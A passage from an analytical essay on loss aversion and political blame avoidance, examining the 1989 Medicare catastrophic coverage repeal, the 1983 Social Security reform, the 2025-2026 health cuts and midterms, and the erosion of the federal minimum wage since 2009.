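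The surtax was not due until people filed their 1989 tax returns the following spring, so most protesters were reacting to a loss they expected. The only new charge most enrollees had already paid was $4 a month.

### Loss aversion or a bad bargain?

The engineer would oppose the Act even if he weighed losses and gains equally, because he would pay $648 for coverage he already has. For most of the richest 30 percent, then, loss aversion and self-interest predict the same opinion.

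Self-interest and loss aversion predict different reactions from enrollees between the 51st and 70th percentiles, who would on average save $112 on medical bills and pay $89 more in premiums and surtax. Someone who weighs the two amounts equally should mildly favor the law. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, the $89 counts as $178, and the same person should oppose it. On these averages, self-interest alone would lead about 30 percent of enrollees to oppose the Act, and loss aversion would raise that to about half.

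In a May 1989 poll, 55 percent of older respondents said that the benefits were not worth the cost. This result is consistent with loss aversion, but a coalition campaigning to change the law commissioned the poll, and several other explanations also predict opposition among people who would have been better off under the law. The calculation also depends on treating lower medical bills as gains. A retiree who sees a hospital bill as a loss would double both figures, and the Act would again look worthwhile. Loss aversion could even have helped the law, because it was meant to protect people from ruinous bills.

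The most direct test is whether people's views depended on how they thought the law would affect them personally. Christine Day (1993), in *Older Americans' Attitudes toward the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, found older people deeply divided. Those with high incomes, those under 75, Republicans and people who distrusted the government were more likely to oppose catastrophic coverage. But how people expected the law to affect their own taxes and benefits did not significantly predict their views. This is a problem for both the self-interest and loss aversion explanations, because each depends on people believing that they would lose.

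Day's study does not rule out either explanation. Income largely determined who owed the surtax, so expected taxes may add little to a model that already includes income. Day also studied attitudes, and the people who wrote to Congress or shouted at Rostenkowski may have had more at stake than those who only disapproved.

### Misinformation, fairness and nursing homes

Some of the opposition rested on false beliefs. Joseph Morreale (1991), in *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, describes fears that older people would have to pay for AIDS patients and for poor mothers and infants. AIDS patients accounted for about 1 percent of projected Medicare spending in 1993, and general taxes would pay for the mothers and infants through Medicaid.

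In polls, people who said they were familiar with the Act were more likely to oppose it, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause of opposition. In the May 1989 poll, 63 percent of them thought its benefits were not worth the cost, compared with 55 percent of everyone asked. AARP was defending the law, but its own December 1988 poll also found slightly more strong opposition among people familiar with it. However, people who expected to owe the surtax had the most reason to read about the law, and someone who had read only the opponents' mailings could honestly claim to be familiar with it.

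Some of the fears about the cost were justified. As Haislmaier points out, the Congressional Budget Office had raised its estimate of the drug program's four-year cost from $5.7 billion to $11.8 billion. Congress's tax staff had also raised its estimate of the share of enrollees who would owe the surtax in 1989, from about 36 to 41 percent.

Many people objected to making only the old pay for the benefit. Working people's taxes had paid for most of Medicare until then, and Congress had just cut income tax rates for other taxpayers. Henry Waxman, a House Democrat who had helped add the drug benefit, wrote after the repeal that the financing caused widespread concern even though less than 40 percent of enrollees would have owed the surtax. In *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better*, Waxman himself called the financing unfair.

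This objection may involve a different reference point. James Flynn (1997), in *Fiscal Policy Implications of the 1988 Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, argues that retirees believed they had already paid for Medicare through a lifetime of payroll taxes, so any new charge felt like being billed twice. Christensen and Kasten estimated that the contributions of a typical man turning 65 in January 1989, including his employer's share and interest, would cover only about 36 percent of his expected hospital benefits. But a sense of entitlement can set a reference point even when it is mistaken, and it could explain why people who owed no surtax were angry about it. To measure its importance, a survey would have had to offer people the same benefits, financed in one version by retirees alone and in the other by all taxpayers.

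The Act also did little about the expense older people feared most, nursing home care, which could cost $30,000 a year or more. Morreale cites estimates of between 25 and 43 percent for an older person's chance of entering a nursing home or similar facility. This omission helps explain why so few people defended the law. It explains the attacks on the law less well, because nobody's nursing home coverage got worse. However, Morreale thinks many people had assumed that "catastrophic" coverage would include nursing homes, and they may have experienced the omission as a loss.

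### The people who did not protest

On average, the poorest tenth of enrollees stood to gain $382 a year under the law, and the richest tenth stood to lose a similar amount, $431. The gain was about 13 percent of the poorest group's income, while the loss was less than 1 percent of the richest group's. The opposition nevertheless came mainly from the better-off, the reverse of the pattern Campbell found in complaints about Social Security payments. Waxman recalled that the people who would benefit most either did not know it or kept quiet, while "the most informed, best-organized seniors" pushed for repeal.

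Loss aversion fits that pattern, but so do several simpler explanations. Affluent people generally take part in politics more than others do. They could also calculate their surtax from last year's tax return, whereas they would gain from the new coverage only if they fell ill. Only about 22 percent of enrollees would qualify for higher Medicare payments in any one year.

The role of organization is harder to assess because the largest seniors' group was on the losing side. AARP had about 30 million members, but its support for the law did not produce a movement to save it comparable to the one for repeal. The opponents were organized too, and included a coalition of 37 seniors' groups. Rother told Rovner that drug companies, which feared price controls, had financed many of the supposedly grassroots groups calling for repeal.

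Repeal was itself a loss, and this is the strongest evidence against a simple loss-aversion account. Congress was taking away unlimited hospital care, which all 33 million enrollees had had since January 1989. The Los Angeles Times, in *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some*, reported an official estimate that repeal would raise Medigap premiums by about 15 percent. That is roughly $9 a month for the average policyholder, nearly twice the $4.90 monthly premium that repeal would save them in 1990. Many people who bought their own Medigap policies and owed no surtax would therefore pay more after repeal.

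Senator John McCain, who had led efforts to delay the surtax, warned that full repeal would provoke an enormous backlash when the 60 percent of enrollees who would never have paid it discovered what they had lost. The backlash did not occur. Fewer than about 500,000 patients a year spent more than 60 days in the hospital, so most enrollees had never used the extra coverage, and many may not have known they had it.

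Congress made enrollment in the 2003 drug benefit voluntary and paid most of the cost with nearly $400 billion in new federal spending. That law survived, but the drug companies supported it this time, so its survival can't show how much the surtax alone mattered in 1989.

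## How legislators hide losses: the 1983 pension reform and the 2025 health cuts

In 1983, Congress delayed Social Security's cost-of-living increases and raised the retirement age by two years, but this provoked nothing like the revolt against the 1988 Medicare surtax. The charges in the Medicare law came early and were easy to see. The contrast suggests that a loss alone is not enough to mobilize people, since the 1983 law should otherwise have been at least as hard to keep. Political scientists who study retrenchment, the cutting or restricting of existing public benefits, explain such differences largely by how easily people can see who took something from them.

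### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular acts than about getting credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", which he defined as greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, a definition closer to loss aversion. Suppose a reform takes $100 from each of a million people and gives $100 to each of another million. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the politician responsible can expect to lose more votes than the reform wins. The politician then benefits from keeping the losers from connecting their losses to the reform, even if this means less gratitude from the winners.

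Politicians can therefore keep a painful choice off the agenda, let someone else decide, find a scapegoat, or abandon an unpopular position for a popular one. If they can't avoid the decision, all sides can "circle the wagons" by accepting responsibility together, so that voters have no innocent party to turn to.

R. Douglas Arnold's 1990 book *The Logic of Congressional Action* argues that voters can hold a legislator responsible for a loss only if they notice it, identify a government action that could have caused it, and see that the legislator contributed to that action, for instance by a recorded vote. Traceability is the ease with which voters can make these links. Arnold thought people were more likely to notice an effect if it was large, came soon after the decision and also hit others around them. They are also more likely to notice it if a rival candidate or an interest group has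 a reason to point it out.

This theory has received little empirical attention, according to *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint that tests it with survey experiments. Some of the better evidence concerns a gain rather than a loss. In *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, Hamel compared two job programs of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, while the Public Works Administration subsidized private companies that employed and paid them. The directly run program won votes for the Democrats who had created it, but the subsidized one had no discernible effect.

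In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson applied this reasoning to the cuts that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher attempted. Their governments used obfuscation, making losses harder to notice or trace, for example by changing a formula or delaying the effect. They used division, cutting some people's benefits but not others', so that those spared had less reason to protest. They also used compensation, giving something to people who might otherwise have resisted.

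### The 1983 Social Security amendments

After protest defeated the Reagan administration's 1981 proposals for Social Security, Reagan gave the problem to a bipartisan commission led by the economist Alan Greenspan. Its 15 members included Claude Pepper, the best-known champion of older people in the House. By late 1982 the program's retirement fund was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time. A few commissioners settled the main terms in private talks with the White House, and the commission reported in January 1983, safely after the midterm elections. Reagan and Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, both endorsed the compromise, and Reagan signed the resulting law in April.

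The law spread its main losses over several groups and several decades.

| Change | Who lost | When they would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay in cost-of-living increases | Everyone drawing benefits | From July 1983 |
| Income tax on up to half of benefits | Single retirees with incomes above $25,000 and couples above $32,000 | From the 1984 tax year |
| Earlier payroll tax increases | Workers and employers | From 1984 |
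| Rise in the full retirement age from 65 to 67 | People born in 1938 or later | From 2000, in full for those born in 1960 or later |

Current pensioners lost most visibly from the delay. A retiree receiving $500 a month would have gotten a 3.5 percent increase in July 1983 but instead got it in January 1984. That cost $17.50 a month for six months, or $105. The change was permanent, so each later increase also came six months later than under the old schedule. With prices rising 3.5 percent a year, the delay reduced a year's benefits by about 1.75 percent. But nobody's check got smaller, and by 1990 few pensioners can have thought of their January raise as six months overdue.

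The 1981 plan had also included a delayed cost-of-living increase, so pensioners could notice such a delay. By 1983, though, fewer politicians were encouraging them to object. The Democrats who had attacked the earlier plan now sponsored the compromise, and Pepper supported it. AARP still opposed the delay, but pensioners who wanted to punish those responsible would have struggled to find a party to vote for. The law also compensated the poorest older people by raising Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with very low incomes.

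The higher retirement age was a bigger loss for the people it affected. Under the old rules, a worker born in 1960 could have claimed a full pension of, say, $1,000 a month at 65. Under the new rules, the same worker gets about $867 at 65 and has to wait until 67 for the full amount. The commission had not agreed on this change. The House added it by 228 votes to 202, so an agreement to share the blame can't explain why it passed. But the change exempted anyone who was already 46, and the worker born in 1960 was about 23.

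The delay hid this loss and also changed what people compared their pensions with. A young worker who hears for 40 years that the retirement age is 67 will probably judge a pension against that age. If the change had applied immediately, someone who was 64 in 1983 would have felt it as a loss of money they were about to receive.

Federal employees' unions did notice the distant losses. They campaigned against a rule that put newly hired federal workers into Social Security, even though it exempted most existing staff, because they worried that the separate pension system their members relied on would suffer. The 23-year-olds who faced a cut in their pensions had no organization with comparable membership and money.

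The 1983 reform is weaker evidence that legislators can hide losses than it looks, because doing nothing would have meant late or reduced checks within months. A pensioner who compared the delay with a missed payment might well have preferred the delay, so loss aversion could even have increased support for the law. Fear of the shortfall, the lack of an opposing party and the distant dates all discouraged protest, and a single case is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

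### The health cuts of 2025

President Trump signed a tax and spending law on July 4, 2025. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to reduce federal health spending by over $1 trillion and leave 10 million more people without insurance, according to *Health Provisions in the 2025 Federal Budget Reconciliation Law* by KFF, a health research and polling nonprofit. Most of the coverage losses would be in Medicaid, and most of those would come after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026.

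| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2025 tax year | New income tax deductions, including for tips, overtime and older people |
| October 1, 2026 | End of Medicaid coverage for refugees and some other legal immigrants |
| November 3, 2026 | Midterm elections |
| January 1, 2027 | Work requirement, eligibility checks every six months and less retroactive coverage |
| October 2027 onward | Gradually lower limits on the provider taxes that many states use to fund Medicaid |
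| October 2028 | Copayments for some adults on Medicaid |

The 1988 Medicare law used the reverse order. The only group on this list to lose Medicaid before the election was made up of noncitizens, who can't vote in federal elections. *Big Beautiful Bill Healthcare Impacts* (2025), a timeline for health providers, puts their loss of coverage five weeks before election day and the start of the work requirement eight weeks after it.

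The work requirement applies to adults who got coverage when states expanded Medicaid, nearly 20 million people as of 2025. Unless they are exempt, they will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. Supporters say this keeps benefits from people who don't deserve them, while critics expect many eligible people to lose coverage over paperwork. Because state agencies will send the notices, someone who loses coverage in the fall of 2027 over a missing form may blame the state, the website or themselves before they blame a member of Congress for a vote in 2025.

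The Guardian, quoted in Political Wire's *Medicaid Work Rules Hit Right After Midterms* (2026), wrote that Republicans had scheduled the most controversial parts of the cuts for the new year. But states also needed time to build systems for checking people's hours, and some warned that they would not be ready. On November 13, ten days after the election, the administration let states put off enforcement until the end of June 2027, as Landi (2026) reported in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. That extra delay came too late to protect anyone in the midterms, so practical problems probably influenced the original dates too, and the dates alone do not prove a plan to hide the cuts from voters.

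Some of the 2025 law's losses took effect sooner. The law also extended work requirements in SNAP, the federal grocery program, to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of children aged 14 to 17. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that participation fell from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a faster drop than official forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to trouble implementing the new rules.

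### A loss on the monthly bill

Another loss came in January 2026, when enhanced subsidies for private insurance bought through the Obamacare marketplaces expired. Democrats had enlarged the subsidies in 2021 and later extended them to the end of 2025. The enhanced subsidies would end unless Congress extended them again, so it didn't have to pass a cut.

In 2025, a single person earning $65,000 paid no more than 8.5 percent of income, or about $460 a month, for a standard plan. In 2026, that person earned too much for any subsidy and owed the full price, which could exceed $1,000 a month for someone in their early sixties. An increase this large easily meets Arnold's requirement that voters notice the effect. The fight over the subsidies had also been conspicuous, because Democrats refused to fund the government in October 2025 without an extension, which led to a 43-day shutdown.

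Marketplace enrollment fell from 22.1 million people in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). The administration attributed the drop to its efforts against fraud, but it coincided with steep increases in what people paid. Many who stayed chose cheaper plans that covered less. KFF's *The Average Marketplace Deductible Grew by About $1,000 Per Person in 2026* (2026) reports that the average deductible, the amount patients pay before most coverage begins, rose from $2,759 to $3,786. For people who switched plans, part of the loss moved from their monthly payments to a deductible they would notice only if they got sick.

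For *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026), KFF reinterviewed 1,117 adults who had held marketplace plans in 2025. Half of those who had returned to the marketplace said their health costs were "a lot higher". People noticed the loss but did not agree on its cause. Among returning enrollees with higher costs, 70 percent put "a lot" of blame on insurance companies, 54 percent on Republicans in Congress, 53 percent on Trump and 52 percent on drug companies.

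Blaming the insurers was partly justified, since they had also raised their prices for 2026. But because insurers send the bills, they are also a convenient scapegoat for a decision in Congress. Party loyalty shaped the answers as well. KFF Health News reported that 60 percent of Republicans put a lot of blame on Democrats in Congress, compared with 34 percent of all registered voters surveyed. Republicans and Democrats could each blame the other party, because the subsidies had run out on a date that Democrats wrote into the law and Republicans let pass.

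Even a loss this visible did not stay in the news on its own. In March 2026, KFF's Larry Levitt said the lapse had mostly "dropped off the current political agenda", although it affected roughly 20 million people (KFF, *ACA Marketplace Survey Event Transcript*, 2026). He expected it to return with the summer's campaigning.

### What the 2026 election can show

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Rovner (2026) called health care a major force behind their victory in *Healthcare Cuts Fuel Democrats' Election Blowout*. The party had made health care one of its main themes. An advocacy group counted $239 million in Democratic advertising on the issue, McMorris (2026) reported in *How Health Care Costs Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Democrats attacked the Medicaid cuts as well as the lapsed subsidies, so postponing the work requirement had not kept it out of the campaign. Republicans'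 votes for the law were on record, and Democrats could advertise a loss that most Medicaid recipients hadn't felt yet.

According to KFF, 83 percent of voters who said that the administration's policies had raised their health costs voted for Democratic House candidates. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the costs changed anyone's vote, because people who already disliked Trump were more likely to blame him for a higher bill, just as Republicans in the earlier survey were more likely to blame Democrats.

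Voters worried about health costs seem to have moved away from the party in power in both 2024 and 2026. KFF's *New Midterm Polling Analyses Capture the Role of Health Costs and Abortion* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of battleground-state voters who were very concerned about health costs said they had chosen the Democratic Senate candidate. In 2024, Trump led Kamala Harris by 54 to 44 percent among the voters most worried about health costs, though the two groups don't match exactly. Worried voters could have turned away from the party in power in 2026 without having heard of either the subsidies or the Medicaid cuts.

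Voters had other reasons to be unhappy. ABC News reported in *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) that three-quarters of them described the economy as "not good" or "poor". KFF found that voters were about as likely to be very concerned about affording gas and groceries as about health costs. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms anyway.

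The number of people who lost subsidies also limits how many votes the lapse alone could have moved. Suppose they cast 7 percent of all votes, and the lapse moved one in ten of them from a Republican to a Democrat. The Democrats' national margin would grow by 1.4 percentage points, enough to decide close races but not to produce a landslide. Friends and relatives might have reacted too, but negativity bias or sympathy would explain their reaction as well as loss aversion would.

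A poll of voters also can't show who decided to vote because of a loss, since it leaves out everyone who stayed home. Before the election, 48 percent of people in marketplace plans said that health costs would have a major impact on whom they voted for, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF: ACA plan enrollees report rising costs for 2026 coverage* (2026). They were predicting their own choices, which people are not very good at. A stronger test would compare how turnout and votes changed after the subsidies lapsed in places where many people had relied on them and in similar places where few had.

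### Do cuts cost votes?

Other countries have made many more cuts, and on average their governments seem to survive them. In 2011, Nathalie Giger and Moira Nelson compared elections across rich democracies and found no general tendency for voters to punish governments that cut welfare benefits. Religious and market-liberal parties even tended to gain votes. Giger and Nelson's later survey work suggested this was partly because only people who supported the welfare state and did not think it harmed the economy punished governments for cuts.

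*Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) pointed to an apparent contradiction between such results and governments' efforts to avoid blame. One possible explanation is that these efforts work. If governments make cuts only when they can delay them or share the responsibility, the cuts that researchers observe will be the relatively safe ones, and the average penalty will be small even if an open cut would be disastrous. Politicians may also overestimate the danger. Both explanations predict the same election results, so they are hard to tell apart.

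The average also hides differences between parties. Several studies found that cuts hurt social democrats more, presumably because their voters expect them to protect benefits. Horn followed governing parties over five elections and concluded that voters punish left-wing parties in particular for unpopular reforms in the long run. Voters who expected a party to protect benefits may judge a cut from a different reference point than voters who elected a party to cut spending.

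A more basic problem with most of this research is that it counted cuts and ignored improvements. Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2017) noted in *Risky business?* that governments often do both in the same year. Suppose a government loses two points in the polls by cutting unemployment benefits and gains two by raising pensions. Its support doesn't change, so a researcher who recorded only the cut would conclude that cuts don't reduce support.

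Lee and colleagues therefore used records of laws that cut benefits and laws that expanded them in Britain and Denmark. Governments lost support when they cut benefits and gained about as much when they expanded them. So the earlier null results do not mean that voters are indifferent to cuts, and Pierson was right that compensation can work. But the finding counts against Weaver's argument, which depends on voters reacting more strongly to losses, and against the expectation that polls will reflect a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.

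Evidence that voters react equally to cuts and expansions does not quite refute the claim that they are more sensitive to losses. Governments advertise expansions and disguise cuts, so voters may still react more strongly to the cuts they notice. To check that, researchers would have to compare cuts and expansions that were equally large and equally easy to trace, but governments have strong reasons to make cuts harder to trace.

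## Losses without a cut: the US minimum wage since 2009

Governments can also let a benefit shrink without passing a law. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, while prices have risen by more than half. Political scientists call this policy drift, which happens when changing circumstances alter the effect of a rule that stays the same. An open cut of the same size would be very hard to get through Congress, but the erosion has provoked little protest. Either workers do not experience it as a loss, or something keeps them from acting on it.

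### How a policy changes when nobody changes it

Pierson concluded from his study of the Reagan and Thatcher years that the welfare state had largely survived. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) objected that American programs had kept their rules but covered less and less of the risk people faced. Researchers who looked only for new laws would miss this decline in coverage.

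Hacker expected drift where it is hard both to turn a policy to new purposes from within and to pass a new law. The minimum wage fits well. Officials can't reinterpret a single dollar figure, and a bill to change it needs the support of the House, the president and usually 60 senators.

Drift can be accidental or deliberate. Hacker's example of deliberate drift is a 1974 law that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans and then only had to stop Congress from amending the law. Politicians who want to avoid blame have a reason to prefer drift to repeal.

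| | Repeal | Hidden cut | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Medicare expansion, 1989 | Higher retirement age, 1983 | Minimum wage since 2009 |
| What Congress does | Abolishes the rule | Changes the rule, with a delayed or obscure effect | Leaves the rule alone |
| Vote to hold against a legislator | Yes | Yes, if voters connect it with the loss | Often none |
| What defenders of the benefit need | To block a bill | To notice a bill and block it | To pass a bill |

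The last row may matter most. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, point out that under drift, a policy's supporters have to pass a change and its opponents only have to block it. Pensioners in 1981 had to stop a proposal, which the American system of government makes fairly easy. Supporters of the minimum wage have to get one enacted, so they could care as much as the pensioners did and still lose.

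### A 36 percent cut

The consumer price index rose from 215.351 in July 2009 to 337.511 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2009, 2026). Prices were therefore 1.567 times as high as in July 2009.

Wage needed in October 2026 to buy what $7.25 bought in July 2009: $7.25 × 1.567 = $11.36

Wage in July 2009 that would have bought what $7.25 buys now: $7.25 ÷ 1.567 = $4.63

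Inflation since July 2009 has had the same effect on the federal minimum wage as a cut from $7.25 to $4.63 that month, a reduction of 36 percent. A full-time worker on $7.25 earns $15,080 a year and would need about $23,600 to live as well as a minimum-wage worker did then. In *The minimum wage is now the lowest it's been in 70 years*, Rogelberg (July 2026) quoted the economist Sylvia Allegretto, who called the period since 2009 the longest stretch of inaction since the federal minimum began in 1938.

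The loss averaged about 2.6 percent a year. Prospect theory implies that several small losses should hurt more than one large loss with the same total, because the value function flattens as losses grow. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, 17 equal yearly cuts would hurt about 40 percent more than a single cut of the same total, if workers adjusted to each cut before the next. The theory can therefore explain why workers mobilized so little only if they do not count the small losses as losses at all.

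A simpler explanation is that few people are affected. By official counts, about 6 percent of hourly workers earned the federal minimum or less in 2010, and only about 1 percent did in 2023. About 30 states have higher minimums, and employers in the rest often pay more than the law requires. In *The Federal Minimum Wage Has Been Basically Repealed*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) treats the federal minimum as nearly irrelevant because market wages have risen above it. A larger group earns more than $7.25 but less than $11.36 and might have gained if the minimum had kept up with prices. Those workers would recognize a loss only if they compared their pay with what they might have earned under a different wage law.

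### A reference point in dollars

Much of the evidence on how people judge pay comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. They telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various business decisions were acceptable or unfair. In one scenario, a company was making a small profit in a town with high unemployment, where many people wanted to work for it. When there was no inflation and the company cut pay by 7 percent, 62 percent of respondents called this unfair. Other respondents heard that inflation was 12 percent and the company raised pay by only 5 percent. Only 22 percent of them called this unfair, although the workers' purchasing power fell by about 6 percent, nearly as much as with the pay cut.

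Kahneman and his coauthors concluded that people judge a new wage against a reference transaction, usually the current wage in dollars. The 5 percent raise looked like a gain because the dollar amount went up. They found a similar pattern without inflation. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it unfair for a small firm whose business had stopped growing to cut wages by 10 percent, but only 20 percent thought it unfair for such a firm to drop a 10 percent annual bonus. Respondents seemed to treat the lost bonus as a forgone gain, even though the workers had been getting it every year.

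By this accounting, a wage frozen at $7.25 is neither a loss nor a gain. Workers might still resent getting no raise, particularly if they expected one, but they can't point to a smaller number on their paychecks.

Another pair of questions may explain even more about the minimum wage. A photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour, and similar shops have begun hiring reliable people at $7. Cutting the employee's pay to $7 was unfair, according to 83 percent of respondents, but 73 percent found it acceptable to pay a replacement $7 after the employee left. Respondents thought the original employee was entitled to the $9 wage but the replacement was not. Minimum-wage jobs have high turnover, and very few people can have held one continuously since 2009. Most of the 36 percent loss was therefore spread across successive workers, each of whom started at $7.25 and saw inflation erode that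 wage for only a few years.

The samples were small, with roughly 100 to 130 people answering each question, and respondents were judging other people's pay. Someone whose own rent is rising may give inflation more attention.

### Money illusion

Money illusion is the habit of thinking in dollar amounts without adjusting for prices. In *Money Illusion* (1997), Shafir, Diamond and Tversky asked people about two women who start similar jobs on $30,000 a year. Ann gets a 2 percent raise in a year without inflation. Barbara gets 5 percent when inflation is 4 percent, so her real raise is about 1 percent. When asked who was doing better in economic terms, 71 percent of respondents correctly chose Ann. But in a second group, nearly two-thirds said Barbara was happier, and a similar majority in a third group thought Ann was more likely to leave her job.

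So most people could adjust for inflation when asked to think in economic terms. But they didn't expect the adjusted figure to determine how someone feels about a raise or whether they quit, and loss aversion is supposed to work through feelings.

The result has held up. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication from 2021 with an effect of 0.28 on a standard measure of association, compared with 0.26 originally. Mees and Franses, in *Are individuals in China prone to money illusion?*, found that Chinese respondents were often somewhat more attentive to real values than Americans, but about equally prone to the illusion when the question was about happiness. Training may reduce the illusion, since in *Money Illusion: Are Economists Different?* university students answered a question about the fairness of a real wage cut, and those studying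 economics or mathematics showed no money illusion.

A brain-imaging study by researchers in Bonn and California, reported in Medical Xpress (2009), suggests that the illusion is more than careless arithmetic. Participants earned money they could spend on goods from a catalog. A brain area involved in processing rewards responded more strongly when earnings and prices were both 50 percent higher, although the money bought the same things.

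Money illusion cannot be the full explanation, because people do notice inflation, and midterm voters worried about gas and groceries. A minimum-wage worker can feel poorer in the supermarket and blame the shop, the president or the oil companies without thinking of a wage law from 2007. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a higher minimum, tries to redirect that complaint in a November 2026 post, *The new Congress can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*. It argues that paychecks no longer cover the essentials because of low pay as well as prices.

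### No date and no author

Arnold's conditions for blaming a legislator are hard to meet when the legislature has done nothing. Congress last voted to raise the minimum wage in 2007, approving three steps that ended at $7.25, and many current members were not in office then. Workers' losses since then cannot be traced to any single day.

On March 5, 2021, the Senate voted 58 to 42 against adding a $15 minimum wage to a pandemic relief bill. Eight members of the Democratic caucus voted no, including Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, whose thumbs-down gesture spread quickly online and brought her a great deal of abuse. The vote did not change the pay of workers earning $7.25, but for a short time it gave people who wanted a raise a specific event to be angry about and specific senators to blame.

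Even a cut with a known date and author may not provoke much protest, though. In March 2025 President Trump rescinded an order that had raised the minimum wage for employees of federal contractors. Wittner (2026), in *How Trump Has Lowered the Wages of American Workers*, a critical opinion piece, reports that the minimum for about 400,000 workers, including janitors and security guards, fell from $17.75 to $13.30 an hour. That was a 25 percent cut in the legal minimum, though employers could keep paying more. The Economic Policy Institute called the decision an attack "you may not have heard about". If an open cut of this size attracted so little notice, the lack of protest over the $7.25 federal minimum can't be entirely due to drift. Low-paid workers have less money and free time for politics than most people, and few belong to unions, so they might not protest much against a visible loss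 either.

### The raise that never came

Workers have to think of the missing raise before they can object to it. Experiments on opportunity costs, the benefits people give up by choosing one thing over another, suggest that people don't automatically think of what they are giving up. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Shane Frederick and colleagues asked people whether they would buy an entertaining video for $14.99. When the alternative was simply not buying it, 75 percent said they would. That fell to 55 percent when people were reminded that not buying the video would leave them the $14.99 for other purchases, which they already knew.

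Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög (2020) tested whether people also overlook opportunity costs in government spending, in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*. Support for a public program fell when the question reminded people that the money could be used for something else. People who overlook what else their taxes could buy will probably also overlook what their wages might have been. Neither study was about wages, so this is an extrapolation, and a raise Congress never passed is harder to picture than $14.99 in one's own pocket.

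According to Galvin and Hacker, activists who want to mobilize voters over drift have to draw attention to something that did not happen and then argue about what would have happened if it had. The second step is difficult for the minimum wage. The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026) describes a long-running debate in which some people think an increase would make the cost of living worse and others worry that employers would hire fewer people. By contrast, a pensioner who loses $100 a month can show the loss without making an economic argument.

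Galvin and Hacker therefore expect organized groups and well-placed politicians, not voters, to lead most fights against drift. They also warn that people may not recognize drift until it is well advanced, and by then those who benefit from it may be too strong to dislodge.

### Feeling entitled to more

A worker who never received $11.36 could still feel deprived of it if they believed they were entitled to it. Passarelli and Tabellini's model of protest, from *Emotions and Political Unrest* (2017), gives one account of how that belief might lead to action. Each person works out what policy would be fair to everyone, given the resources available, but gives their own group too much weight. If they get less than that policy would give them, they become angry, and doubling the shortfall more than doubles the anger. They join a protest if the anger outweighs the trouble of going, and they get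 more out of joining if others from their group are there.

The model's prediction for the minimum wage depends on what workers think is fair. A worker who thinks the legal minimum is fair because it is the law would see no shortfall at $7.25 in any year. For a worker who believes full-time work should pay for a modest apartment, the shortfall grows with the rent. That worker would feel little at first and then get angry increasingly quickly, and each person who joined a protest would make the next more willing to join. A long calm followed by a sudden burst of protest would fit this model well.

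*The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*, a review of workplace research, also finds that people compare what they get with what they think they are entitled to, and treat a shortfall as a loss. But Kahneman and his coauthors doubted that people's sense of entitlement stays fixed. In their view, people use a wage as their reference because it is normal, not because it is just, and terms that seem unfair at first can become the new standard once people stop thinking of alternatives. Truthdig's *Step 1 for Democrats* (2026) counters this adjustment by calling an increase "the raise they deserve", as though workers already had a claim to it.

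### Getting used to slow change

Some of the best evidence on how quickly people's sense of normal changes comes from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analyzed over two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but if the same unusual temperatures kept coming back, they posted less about them within a few years. The researchers estimated that people based their idea of normal weather mainly on the weather of two to eight years earlier.

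If workers' sense of normal pay adjusts as quickly as people's sense of normal temperature, they will never notice most of the erosion. A worker who compares today's $7.25 with its value in October 2021, for instance, would see a loss of about 18 percent in purchasing power, half the loss since 2009. But the sense of normal pay may adjust more slowly, since people remember their past earnings better than past temperatures.

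Moore and colleagues also found that extreme temperatures kept making people's posts more negative after they had stopped remarking on the weather. So silence about a slow change is poor evidence that people no longer mind it. Workers may likewise have stopped talking about a wage that still makes them unhappy.

Slow change is easier to notice when it crosses a threshold. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed people either a town's average winter temperature for each year or only whether its lake had frozen. Both records reflected the same warming trend, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations across experiments with 799 participants. Follow-up work suggested that a run of frozen winters followed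 by a run of ice-free ones creates an impression of sudden change, even when the warming is steady.

For the minimum wage, the federal poverty guideline is such a line. In 2024 a full-time worker on $7.25 an hour earned $20 a year more than the guideline for a single person, and in 2025 the guideline rose above those earnings. Rogelberg's article used the phrase "officially a poverty wage" in its headline. The worker lost only a few percent of purchasing power that year, much less than in the previous years combined, but "below the poverty line" is easier to explain than a price index that has risen from 215 to 338. Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought a change was, so we don't yet know whether crossing such a line leads people to demonstrate.

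### When workers did mobilize

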